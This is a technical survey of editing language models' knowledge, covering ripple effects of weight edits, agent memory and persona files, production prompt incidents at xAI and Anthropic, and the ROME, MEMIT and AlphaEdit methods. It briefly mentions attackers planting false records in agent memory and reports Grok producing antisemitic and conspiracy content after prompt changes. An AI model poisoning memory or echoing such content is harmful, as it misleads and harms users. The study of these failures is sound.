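On the newer Llama 3 8B, earlier methods scored between 94 and 99% on the edited facts themselves, but only 37 to 49% on questions that needed an extra step of reasoning. After an edit that makes Lyon the capital of France, such a question might be which river flows through the French capital. Huang and colleagues' method plans the changes to an edited fact and its neighbours together, and rejects edits that look likely to fail. It raised the score on these questions to 58%. It also scored 72% on leaving the subject's other facts unchanged, compared with 59% for the best earlier method,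 but its score on the edited facts themselves was about three points lower than that of the strongest alternative.

It is hard to make an edit carry over to the facts that should change with it without disturbing others, because the same change to the weights affects both. Huang and colleagues found that facts were more likely to be disturbed when the model represented many related facts in similar ways. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a method can't handle the facts to change and the facts to keep separately.

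The connections inside a model needn't match the logical ones. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, point out that an edit can affect two researchers together merely because their names often appear in the same texts. They therefore measure ripples by similarity of topic instead of by logical implication:

R(x) = average of (score before − score after), over topics at distance x from the target

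Rinberg and colleagues plot a model's loss of knowledge as a curve against distance from the target topic. They tested eight methods for removing knowledge about biological weapons from Llama 3 8B, and in each case the loss was greatest for topics close to the target and shrank with distance. They deliberately don't define an ideal curve, since how much loss is acceptable depends on the purpose. The measure also doesn't distinguish warranted changes from damage. If someone had edited a model to make Lyon the capital of France, a correctly updated answer about the location of embassies would count as a loss, because the test takes its correct answers from Wikipedia.

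Every ripple test needs someone to decide what should change. Cohen and colleagues wrote rules by hand for each type of relation, and concede that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect. Huang and colleagues checked 200 of the lists of consequences they had built automatically for RippleEdits, and found that 92.5% were free of errors and conflicts. A score on such a test measures how well a model matches one reasonable list, and other lists may be just as reasonable.

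### Replies to the argument

One reply is that people don't revise their beliefs perfectly either. Someone who hears that a friend has moved may still send a birthday card to the old address months later. The AGM theory of belief revision assumes a reasoner who sees every logical consequence of every belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an unrealistic idealisation. Hase and colleagues add that an agent that spent all its time making its beliefs consistent would never get anything done, so it can be rational to stop when they are good enough.

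This is a fair objection to demanding perfect consistency, but it means accepting that contradictions will remain after an edit, and someone has to decide which are harmless. It also matters whether a model's mistakes lean in one direction. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open models to choose between candidates, one of whom had priority, and then withdrew the priority. The models were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when that candidate also had the highest score and so should still have won. Letting the models reason briefly first raised the lower figure to 74.5%.

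When one reason for a conclusion was withdrawn in the context window, the models tended to drop the conclusion too, even if another reason for it was still there. An owner makes a similar change when editing an agent's notes. If the bakery owner withdraws a remark about a supplier's low prices, the agent might stop recommending that supplier even though its deliveries are the most reliable.

The editor can also specify the consequences of a change. *EVEDIT* (2024) proposes describing an event instead of a bare fact. For example, an editor might write that parliament voted to move the government to Lyon next year and gave embassies five years to follow. The description indicates which existing knowledge to hold fixed while working out the rest. Some training methods, such as the one in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), go further and describe a whole background world.

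This reply weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. The editor has settled some of the open questions, but only by specifying a larger set of facts instead of one. No description covers everything, and for changes near the centre of Quine's fabric, nobody knows what a full description would contain. Hase and colleagues ask what would follow if the moon were made of cheese. It is unclear, for example, whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

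Many edits, such as updating a supplier's phone number, need only local success and don't require a theory of entrenchment. One can also treat a language model as a kind of database, as Hase and colleagues discuss. In that case, the people who maintain it are responsible for keeping it consistent, and a contradiction is an error in their records.

This is the strongest reply for everyday use, but it makes success depend on what the system does with the fact. An agent uses facts to make plans as well as to answer questions, so a supplier's new address may affect delivery times, transport costs and which orders can arrive before the weekend. The bakery owner can list those tasks and try each one after the edit, but nobody could list every task that depends on the capital of France.

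## Editing an agent's notes, persona files and system prompt

The easiest edits change only the text that the harness supplies, not the weights. Their effects can still be hard to contain, because agents copy and rework their records as they run, and a sentence about one topic can affect replies about another.

### Adding, merging, summarising and deleting records

Agents usually manage their records with a few simple tools. For example, the memory tools in *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents on tasks with a lot of text, let an agent create, read, update and delete files that persist between conversations.

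Adding a record is the safest of these operations because it leaves the existing records unchanged. But a memory that only grows soon fills with repeats and contradictions. It also takes up room in the context window, which the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes as limited and shared between memory and several other things. Most harnesses therefore merge or summarise records at some point.

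Suppose the bakery's agent has one note that the boxes arrived late on 3 May and another that they arrived late on 17 May. A merge might replace both with "This supplier often delivers late". The new note is shorter and probably more useful, but it omits the dates. If the owner later learns that the second delay was the bakery's own mistake, the merged note won't show that it was based partly on that delivery.

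Deleting a record removes one copy of its text. By then, the harness may have made other copies, including some that a person wouldn't recognise as text. Many harnesses search notes by meaning as well as by exact words. An embedding model, which is separate from the agent's main model, turns each passage into a vector and does the same with the search query. The software then ranks the passages by how similar the two vectors are, usually with

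sim(q, v) = (q · v) / (|q| |v|)

where q is the query's vector and v is the passage's. The result is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction, which tends to happen when the texts have similar meanings. The software computes v when it saves the note and keeps it in an index, often with a copy of the passage. If someone deletes the note without updating the index, a search can still return the old passage.

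| Copy | What may remain in it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a day or conversation | The same claim in other words | Rewrite the summary from the remaining records |
| Search index | The vector, and often the passage | Delete the entry or rebuild the index |
| Profile of the user | A conclusion drawn from the record | Check which other records support the conclusion |
| Current conversation | The full text, if the harness has already loaded it | Start a new session |

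Searching the files for the supplier's name would find some of these copies. It would miss a profile line such as "prefers low prices to fast delivery", which doesn't name the supplier, though the agent might have inferred it from a note about them.

Deleting a record is especially awkward when a summary combines it with others. Dropping the whole summary would lose too much. The harness can write a new one only if it has kept the original notes instead of discarding them to save space.

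*Context Engineering* (2026) warns that an error left in an agent's memory will come back at every later step, because the agent keeps working from it. Attackers can exploit this by planting false records in the agent's memory store, a risk Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*.

### When a model rewrites its whole memory at once

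Some systems update an agent's memory by having the model rewrite everything it has saved. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Context Engineering* that this can erase most of the memory in a single step. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet, an existing method of this type, on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which an agent completes tasks by writing code.

At step 60, the memory was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the same agent scored with no learned memory.

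When a model rewrites its whole memory, it loses any line it fails to repeat. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. If the software instead edits the memory as a list, one item at a time, each line stays until something removes it.

The reported collapse comes from one run, which shows that it can happen but not how often. The paper's controlled comparison is stronger evidence. Its method, ACE, stores memory as a list of short items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or done harm. The model attempts a task, reviews the attempt for lessons, and writes new items. Ordinary code adds these to the list, so the model never has to reproduce the old ones. From time to time, the software compares the items' vectors and merges near-duplicates.

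They ran ACE in this form and in a version without the item-by-item updates:

| Agent on AppWorld | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| No learned memory | 63.7% | 42.9% |
| ACE without item-by-item updates | 67.3% | 46.4% |
| ACE with item-by-item updates | 76.2% | 64.3% |

A scenario is a group of related tasks, and it counts as complete only if the agent completes all of them. Learning from experience raised the average of the two measures by 17.0 points with item-by-item updates and by 3.6 points without them.

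The drawback is that the memory grows long. ACE's memory more than doubled the text the model had to process for each AppWorld task, although a provider can reuse much of that processing from one call to the next. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that ACE's memory grew to about 80,000 tokens after five passes over the training examples. On FiNER, a test of labelling figures in financial documents, ACE scored 70% with a memory of that size. The rival method scored 75% with 20,000 tokens and 73% with 1,500.

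Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that a memory doesn't have to be long. ACE scored 78.6% on FiNER with its memory capped at 10,000 tokens, and 78.3% with a cap of 100,000. Shortening a memory therefore isn't harmful in itself, but it becomes harmful when the model drops useful lines and nothing checks what was removed.

Item-by-item editing also doesn't protect an agent from saving something false. When ACE learned during the FiNER test without seeing the correct answers, it scored 67.3%, below the unaided model's 70.7%. In another test, Zhang and colleagues deliberately added harmful lessons. The score fell to 66.7% when they did this at every step, but was still 76.1% when they did it at every fifth step. A memory can evidently contain a fair number of bad items and still help on average, which makes the bad items harder to notice.

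Zhang and colleagues suggest that an owner could delete private or outdated items, since people can read them. They leave this for future work, and the owner would still have to find any summaries or profiles made from the deleted items.

### How much a persona file affects

Wilson and colleagues measured how much a persona file matters by running 13 OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One agent had the default set-up. Of the other 12, four differed from it only in the persona file (SOUL.md), four only in the underlying model, and four only in the rules file (AGENTS.md).

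| What differed from the default agent | Average words per post or comment |
|---|---|
| Nothing (default agent) | 92 |
| SOUL.md | 9 to 261 |
| Underlying model | 96 to 216 |
| AGENTS.md | 66 to 93 |

Replacing the persona file changed the length of posts more than replacing the model did. It also affected behavior that was less obviously part of the persona, such as how many of the site's communities an agent posted in. An agent whose persona was to speak rarely but with certainty posted in five, compared with eight for the default agent.

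The comparison somewhat favors the persona file, though. Wilson and colleagues wrote the personas to be as different as possible, and two of them were meant to be talkative or terse. The changes to AGENTS.md affected how freely the agents could act and whether they kept their memory, neither of which has much to do with length. One of those agents, which had to check each action and lost its memory after every session, posted in 11 communities, more than any other agent in the study. Each set-up had only one agent, so some of these differences may also be due to chance. The researchers also swapped whole persona files, so their results can't show how much effect changing a single sentence would have.

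### An agent that stopped answering as Paul

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) examines what happens when an agent keeps its history but loses its persona. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul was running on a customised version of OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its user talked to it on Discord, and between conversations the harness sent it scheduled "heartbeat" messages, prompting it to check whether anything needed attention and to reply with a fixed code if nothing did.

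After a series of heartbeats, the user sent an ordinary greeting. The agent replied on Discord as if Paul were somebody else and claimed that it could not send Discord messages. When the user pointed this out, the conversation went back to normal.

Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had gradually crowded out the persona. But in 46 tests that kept the persona in the system prompt on every turn, including an exact replay of the incident, the agent never failed this way.

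The cause was in the harness, which added the persona to the system prompt when it started a session but not when it resumed one. In a two-turn test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second. The model's input still contained the whole conversation, including the messages the agent had written as Paul. An owner who edited SOUL.md and tested it with one message in a new session would have seen the edit work, because the fault only began with the second message.

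In the main experiment, Fraile Navarro ran 60 sessions, each with 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats followed by the user's original greeting. A reply counted as a failure if it contained the heartbeat code, if the agent didn't recognise that it was on Discord, or if it treated Paul as someone else. None of the 20 sessions failed when the harness supplied the persona on every turn, but 37 of 40 failed when it supplied the persona only on the first turn. Of those 40, all ten with a single heartbeat failed, and adding more heartbeats didn't raise the failure rate.

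The missing text also contained the heartbeat instructions and details about the chat channel, so its absence might have confused the agent for reasons unrelated to the persona. Fraile Navarro partly ruled this out. Restoring the text just before the greeting prevented the failure in 10 of 10 sessions, and restoring it without the line that named Discord as the channel prevented the failure in another 10 of 10.

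Losing the persona text from the system prompt wasn't enough to cause a failure. In 20 sessions without that text, Fraile Navarro replaced the heartbeats with a conversation between the agent and a person that showed plenty of Paul's personality. The agent carried on as Paul in all 20. Heartbeat exchanges contain hardly any of Paul's manner for the model to continue, and they are also automated. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences explains the failures.

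The most worrying result is that agents that seemed to have recovered rarely identified themselves by their persona afterwards. Fraile Navarro sent the failing agents the same correction the user had sent in the original incident, and 13 of 37 went back to normal conversation. When asked "who am I talking to right now?" in follow-up sessions, only 1 of 18 agents that had recovered this way answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 that had kept the persona text throughout. A typical recovered agent replied "I'm Claude", while one that had kept its persona replied "Paul Opus 4.5 under the hood".

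Fraile Navarro revised the scoring scheme behind these counts after the human and model scorers disagreed about replies that mentioned both names. The original scheme gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17, so the choice of scheme hardly affects the conclusion.

The stored conversation gave the agent facts about Paul but didn't reliably make it answer as Paul. "Claude" was a reasonable answer once the system prompt stopped assigning another name, because the model had learned that name in training. Rules could be lost in the same way. If a harness dropped AGENTS.md from resumed sessions, the bakery's agent could still look up last month's box order and chat about it, but the model would no longer receive the instruction to ask before spending money. The owner might not notice until the agent placed an order without asking.

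Users may not see the failures. Paul's harness discarded any reply that consisted only of the heartbeat code, so it would have deleted 9 of the 37 failed replies before anyone could read them. OpenClaw's developers later changed the default so the harness supplies the persona on every turn, but kept the old behaviour as an option. Fraile Navarro tested one model on one harness, so a missing persona may affect other combinations more or less.

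### Restoring the persona but keeping the memories

Tallam tested the reverse case, restoring an agent's persona but keeping the memories it had formed in the meantime. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Its first self-description called for careful, thorough answers that were open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that called for concise, decisive answers with few caveats.

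The agent then received a series of requests for speed. One was to remember that momentum mattered more to the team than completeness. The agent decided which of these exchanges to save. Finally, Tallam restored the original self-description and left the memories in place.

Tallam measured the effect with five tasks that gave incomplete information, such as advising on an odd-looking payment or a contract with a vague clause. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several scales. The table shows the average scores on three of those scales.

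| Condition | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original self-description | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited self-description | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edited self-description, with memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the score for decisive style from 2.0 to 7.0. After Tallam restored the file, the score was still 5.4. The share of the shift that remained is

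(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

Tallam calls this a hysteresis ratio, after the term in physics for an effect that outlasts its cause. A ratio of 0 would mean that restoring the file completely restored the behaviour, and a ratio of 1 would mean that it made no difference.

The figure is rough. Each score is an average of five whole numbers, so one extra point on one task would change the ratio by 0.04. It also depends on which scale is used. The same calculation for thoroughness gives 3.0 / 3.2, or 0.94. The experiment used five tasks and one small model, and its judge was another model, which may not score answers as a person would. Tallam calls the result a proof of concept.

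The design also lacks a comparison with an agent that kept its original self-description throughout. The messages asked for speed outright, so that agent might have saved the same requests and become more decisive too. In that case, the leftover shift would come from the user's requests rather than the edited persona. Some owners would want that shift, since the agent would be following the user's stated preferences.

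Restoring the persona worked every time with Paul but only partly in Tallam's experiment, probably because of the rest of the input. Nothing in Paul's history conflicted with the Paul persona, whereas the memories in Tallam's experiment directly contradicted the restored self-description.

Someone who wants to undo a persona edit should therefore also check what the agent has saved since the edit. A dated backup of the persona and memory files together makes this possible. But if the bakery owner just restored a month-old backup, the agent would also lose everything useful it had learned that month, such as the supplier's new phone number.

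### Small prompt changes in production

Companies have seen similar effects in their products. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a user who had asked about a baseball player's salary.

xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt that instructed it to give a specific response on a political topic, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company also acknowledged that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. The instruction was in the prompt whatever the user asked about, even though it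 concerned a single topic.

Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a software update on 7 July had mistakenly restored some old instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. xAI experimented with the prompt and traced the behaviour to three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

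According to xAI, these three lines led Grok to go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. An instruction to match a post's tone would probably do no harm when the post is friendly, so testing only on friendly posts could have missed the problem.

Removing the lines didn't remove what Grok had already posted. On 15 July, xAI described a further problem with its newer model, Grok 4, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). When users asked for its surname, the model didn't have one, so it searched the web and found viral posts about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The earlier output was now on the web, outside xAI's control, and a search tool brought it back into the context window. xAI then changed the prompt again to tell the model not to base its answers on what earlier versions of Grok had stated.

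Outsiders had little chance of spotting the July fault in advance. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, but Willison found that the line about political correctness didn't appear in their published history.

In a much milder case, Anthropic's ordinary testing missed a harmful instruction. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that on 16 April 2026 the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to shorten its answers. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final replies, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had found no loss of quality.

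An instruction about length in Claude Code's prompt made Claude slightly worse at programming. Anthropic found this while investigating complaints that users had been making since March for other reasons. It ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to find out what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. The company says the instruction caused the problem in combination with other changes to the prompt, so testing it alone might not have revealed the drop.

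One of the earlier faults resembles what happened to Paul. From 26 March, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept clearing it on every later turn. The model kept working, but increasingly without any record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, partly because it only affected sessions that had been idle. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

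Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it releases changes gradually if they might make the model less capable. The bakery owner can do something similar by running a few dozen saved requests before and after each edit and comparing the answers. The set should include requests unrelated to the edit, and the owner should send some requests in a session that the agent has resumed after a break.

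## How a single fact is rewritten in a model's weights

A change to the weights doesn't depend on the harness supplying any text, unlike an edit to a note or prompt. The best-known way to change one fact is locate-then-edit. The editor finds a layer that matters for recalling the fact, then computes a small correction to one matrix in that layer.

### Keys and values in a feed-forward block

Locate-then-edit methods change only W_out, the second matrix of a feed-forward block, or W for short. They treat the expanded vector that W multiplies as a key k and the block's output as a value v:

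v = W k

In "The capital of France is", the relevant key is at "France", the last token of the subject, because it identifies what the sentence is about. The value is the information the block adds about France, which may include Paris among many other things. Attention in later layers carries this information to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next token.

One matrix stores values for many subjects, so a new value for France also shifts the output for any subject whose key overlaps with the key for France. The other subjects would stay unchanged only if their keys were all perpendicular to that one. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, a key has 16,384 numbers, so at most 16,384 keys can be perpendicular to one another. The model was trained on text about far more subjects than that, so their keys overlap.

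### Finding a layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced both an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), and a procedure for choosing the layer, causal tracing. Causal tracing runs the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In a normal run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the software saves all its internal vectors.
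2. In a second run, the software adds random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In a third run, the noise is still there, but the software puts back one saved vector, at one token and one layer. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more that spot matters.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Putting back a single vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, feed-forward blocks accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

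### Computing the new value

The editor next finds a value that would produce the new answer. The editor leaves the weights alone for now and replaces the block's output at "France" with a trial vector. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment also used to train models, changes this vector until the model gives "Lyon" a high probability. The final vector is the wanted value, v*.

ROME adds two safeguards. It penalises trial vectors that change how the model completes "France is a", so that the model still treats France as a country. When computing the key and the value, it also puts short random passages in front of the sentence and averages over them, so that the edit doesn't depend on one context.

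Even so, the search optimizes almost entirely for making one word more likely after one sentence. This may partly explain why edited models so often produce the new word in negated sentences too.

### Solving for the change to the matrix

The editor now has a key k and a wanted value v*, and needs a change Δ to the matrix W. The error to correct is r = v* − Wk. Let K₀ be a matrix whose columns are the keys of facts to preserve, and V₀ the matrix of their present values. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, put the problem in a form that covers the main methods. Choose the Δ that minimises

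λ1 ‖(W + Δ)k − v*‖² + λ2 ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

The first term measures how far the edited matrix misses the new value, and the second measures how much it disturbs the old ones. The weights λ1 and λ2 set how much each counts. Since WK₀ already equals V₀, the second term is just λ2 ‖ΔK₀‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ (λ1 k kᵀ + λ2 K₀K₀ᵀ) = λ1 r kᵀ

and therefore

Δ = λ1 r kᵀ (λ1 k kᵀ + λ2 K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

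Nobody has a list of every key a model uses, but the formula requires only K₀K₀ᵀ, which measures how strongly the preserved keys lie along each direction. Editors estimate it by running the model on Wikipedia text.

### A worked example

In a small example, W is the identity matrix with two inputs and two outputs, so every input comes out unchanged. The preserved keys are (2, 0) and (0, 1), which makes K₀K₀ᵀ = diag(4, 1), a matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The key to edit is k = (1, 1), and the wanted value is (1, 3). Currently Wk = (1, 1), so r = (0, 2). The first output is already right, and the second has to rise by 2.

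With λ1 = λ2 = 1, the matrix in brackets has rows (5, 1) and (1, 2). Its inverse has rows (2/9, −1/9) and (−1/9, 5/9). Multiplying kᵀ by the inverse gives the row (1/9, 4/9), and multiplying r by this row gives Δ, with rows (0, 0) and (2/9, 8/9).

The second output for k therefore rises by 2/9 + 8/9 = 10/9, from 1 to about 2.11, a little over halfway to 3. The edit also unintentionally raises the second output for the input (1, 0) from 0 to 2/9 (about 0.22).

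| Edit | Second output for k (target 3) | Change for input (1, 0) | Change for input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ1 = 1 | 2.11 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| λ1 = 10 | 2.85 | 0.37 | 1.48 |
| λ1 approaching infinity | 3.00 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Confined to the second direction | 3.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

In each of the top three rows, the change for (0, 1) is four times the change for (1, 0), because the preserved keys count four times as heavily in the first direction. Raising λ1 makes the whole change larger and keeps that ratio, so a more accurate edit does more damage elsewhere.

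The bottom row assumes different preserved keys, which use only the first direction, so K₀K₀ᵀ = diag(4, 0). A change confined to the second direction therefore does not affect their outputs. This edit produces the target output exactly and does not change the output for (1, 0), but it changes the output for (0, 1) by 2, more than in any other row. That is harmless only if no fact depends on (0, 1), and the editor's sample of preserved keys may be too small to show whether one does.

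### How ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit differ

ROME requires the edited matrix to produce v* exactly, which corresponds to letting λ1 grow without limit. It edits one fact in one layer. In GPT-J this is layer 6. Writing C for K₀K₀ᵀ, the change is

Δ = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Every row of this Δ is a multiple of the same vector, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their own collection of 21,919 false statements. On GPT-J, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 99.9% of edits and 99.1% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the old answer was still more probable in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before editing. Finetuning a single layer inserted the new answer just as reliably, but preserved the old answer for only 10.3% of similar subjects.

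One edit to GPT-2 XL changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model then wrote that Curie often collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit had affected other statements about Curie, but the model made up the details. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy and astrophysics, close to its answer before the edit. An edit also works in only one direction. Changing the Space Needle's location to Paris in the model doesn't change which landmark it names for Seattle; that needs a separate edit.

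*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which edits many facts at once. MEMIT replaces k and r with matrices that have one column per fact. It computes the best compromise, with a small error on each fact, whereas ROME imposes an equality. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two objectives.

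MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). The first layer supplies a sixth of the required shift, the second a fifth of what is still missing, and so on, and the software recomputes the vectors after each layer. When Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% of the time when the prompt was paraphrased. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%, but it had little room to fall because the unedited model already got most of them wrong.

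*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) confines the change to directions along which the preserved keys have only small components. It estimates K₀K₀ᵀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and splits it into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how large the keys' components are along it. It discards every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01 and uses a projection matrix P to restrict the change to the rest, so that ΔPK₀ is close to zero. Liu and colleagues show that this corresponds to letting λ2 grow without limit, apart from a small extra term.

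In the worked example with diag(4, 1), both eigenvalues are above the cut-off, so AlphaEdit would have no direction left to use and change nothing. MEMIT would still make most or part of the edit, depending on λ1, while causing the damage. With diag(4, 0), AlphaEdit would use only the second direction. The extra term, which keeps the change small, would then leave the second output at 2 instead of 3. This shortfall shrinks when more of the key lies in the free directions.

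The guarantee covers only the keys in the sample. Fang and colleagues found that after 2,000 consecutive edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B still gave the right answer for 67.9% of neighbouring subjects, compared with 51.6% after MEMIT and 89.5% before any editing. AlphaEdit evidently reduces the damage without preventing it, and Slocum and colleagues found that the beliefs it implants are shallow.

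### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Causal tracing pointed to the middle layers, and edits there worked, so the two methods seemed to support each other. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one, and edited it with ROME at nine layers. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing finds the fact.

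Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing had located a fact. At most layers, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was close to zero. At layer 6 it was −0.13, meaning that edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing placed there. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

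ROME's results alone may leave little for tracing to explain, since ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two kinds of finetuning, and goals besides inserting a false fact, such as erasing or strengthening a true one. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in scores on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most in an artificial task in which the editor trains the model to give the true answer to the same noisy input that tracing uses.

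Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the other layers contribute, because each layer adds to the same vector. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

A successful edit is also little evidence that the model stores the behaviour at the edited location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, looked for the best possible edit at a given location inside a model. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen locations changed the model's behaviour as effectively as training the whole model.

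Tracing may point to different layers for the same fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris to layer 16 with the wording "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle, the result varied between layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, but an editor who relied on tracing would have had to choose a layer based on the sentence's wording.

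*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) defends a narrower form of localisation, arguing in reply to Hase and colleagues that the kind of localisation matters. Some methods locate the components that turn a recalled fact into an answer in the required format, and edits to those components can fail when a question calls for another format. Finetuning only the components that look up the fact produced more robust edits, because the old information no longer entered the later layers in any form.

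Another reply is that some layers are better to edit than others, even if tracing individual facts is of little use. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited each fact at every layer of three models to find the best layer for that fact, then compared the results with using a single fixed layer for all facts. On most of their five datasets, the fixed layer did nearly as well, usually with more than 95% of edits succeeding. The largest gaps were on WikiBio, a set of longer biographical texts, where GPT-2 XL scored 89.0% with the best layer for each text, 82.6% with the fixed layer and only 68.9% with the layer chosen by tracing.

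The best layers to edit were much the same across datasets but differed between models. Datta and colleagues also propose a quicker way to find them, which compares the weight changes that the old and new answers would require in each layer. This method beat tracing in most comparisons, though the average gain on their overall score was only about 2%. Tracing beat picking a layer at random.

So tracing has some value as a rough guide to a model as a whole. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same pattern in models that fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and trial edits both pointed to the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject, but the two ranges only partly overlapped, so they chose the layers by trying edits and measuring the results. Anyone editing a new model can do the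 same with a sample of facts, then use those layers for the remaining facts.

### Success rates under realistic testing

The success rates so far come mostly from tests that heavily favor the edit. To measure how much this matters, *The Mirage of Model Editing* introduces QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established general-knowledge collections. The researchers used only questions that a model had got wrong, edited in the right answer, and asked again. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, so earlier edits couldn't interfere.

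On Llama 2 7B Chat, six editing methods averaged about 97% with the scoring that earlier studies used, and 38.5% when the same edits were scored under realistic conditions. The drop varied widely by method. A corrected version of ROME still scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, while GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, fell from 98.3% to 1.2%. On Llama 3 8B, ROME fell from 98.7% to 69.1%.

To find the cause, the researchers changed the test conditions one at a time on Llama 3 8B, using 3,000 of the questions. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a finetuning method.

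| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test, with the same prompt as in the edit | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| The model builds on its own words, not the correct answer's | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| A second model judges the whole answer, with no credit for partial matches | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

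The final figures for ROME and MEMIT are well below their results on the full set, and chance in picking the questions would not explain so large a gap. The size of each step is therefore more informative than the level it ends at.

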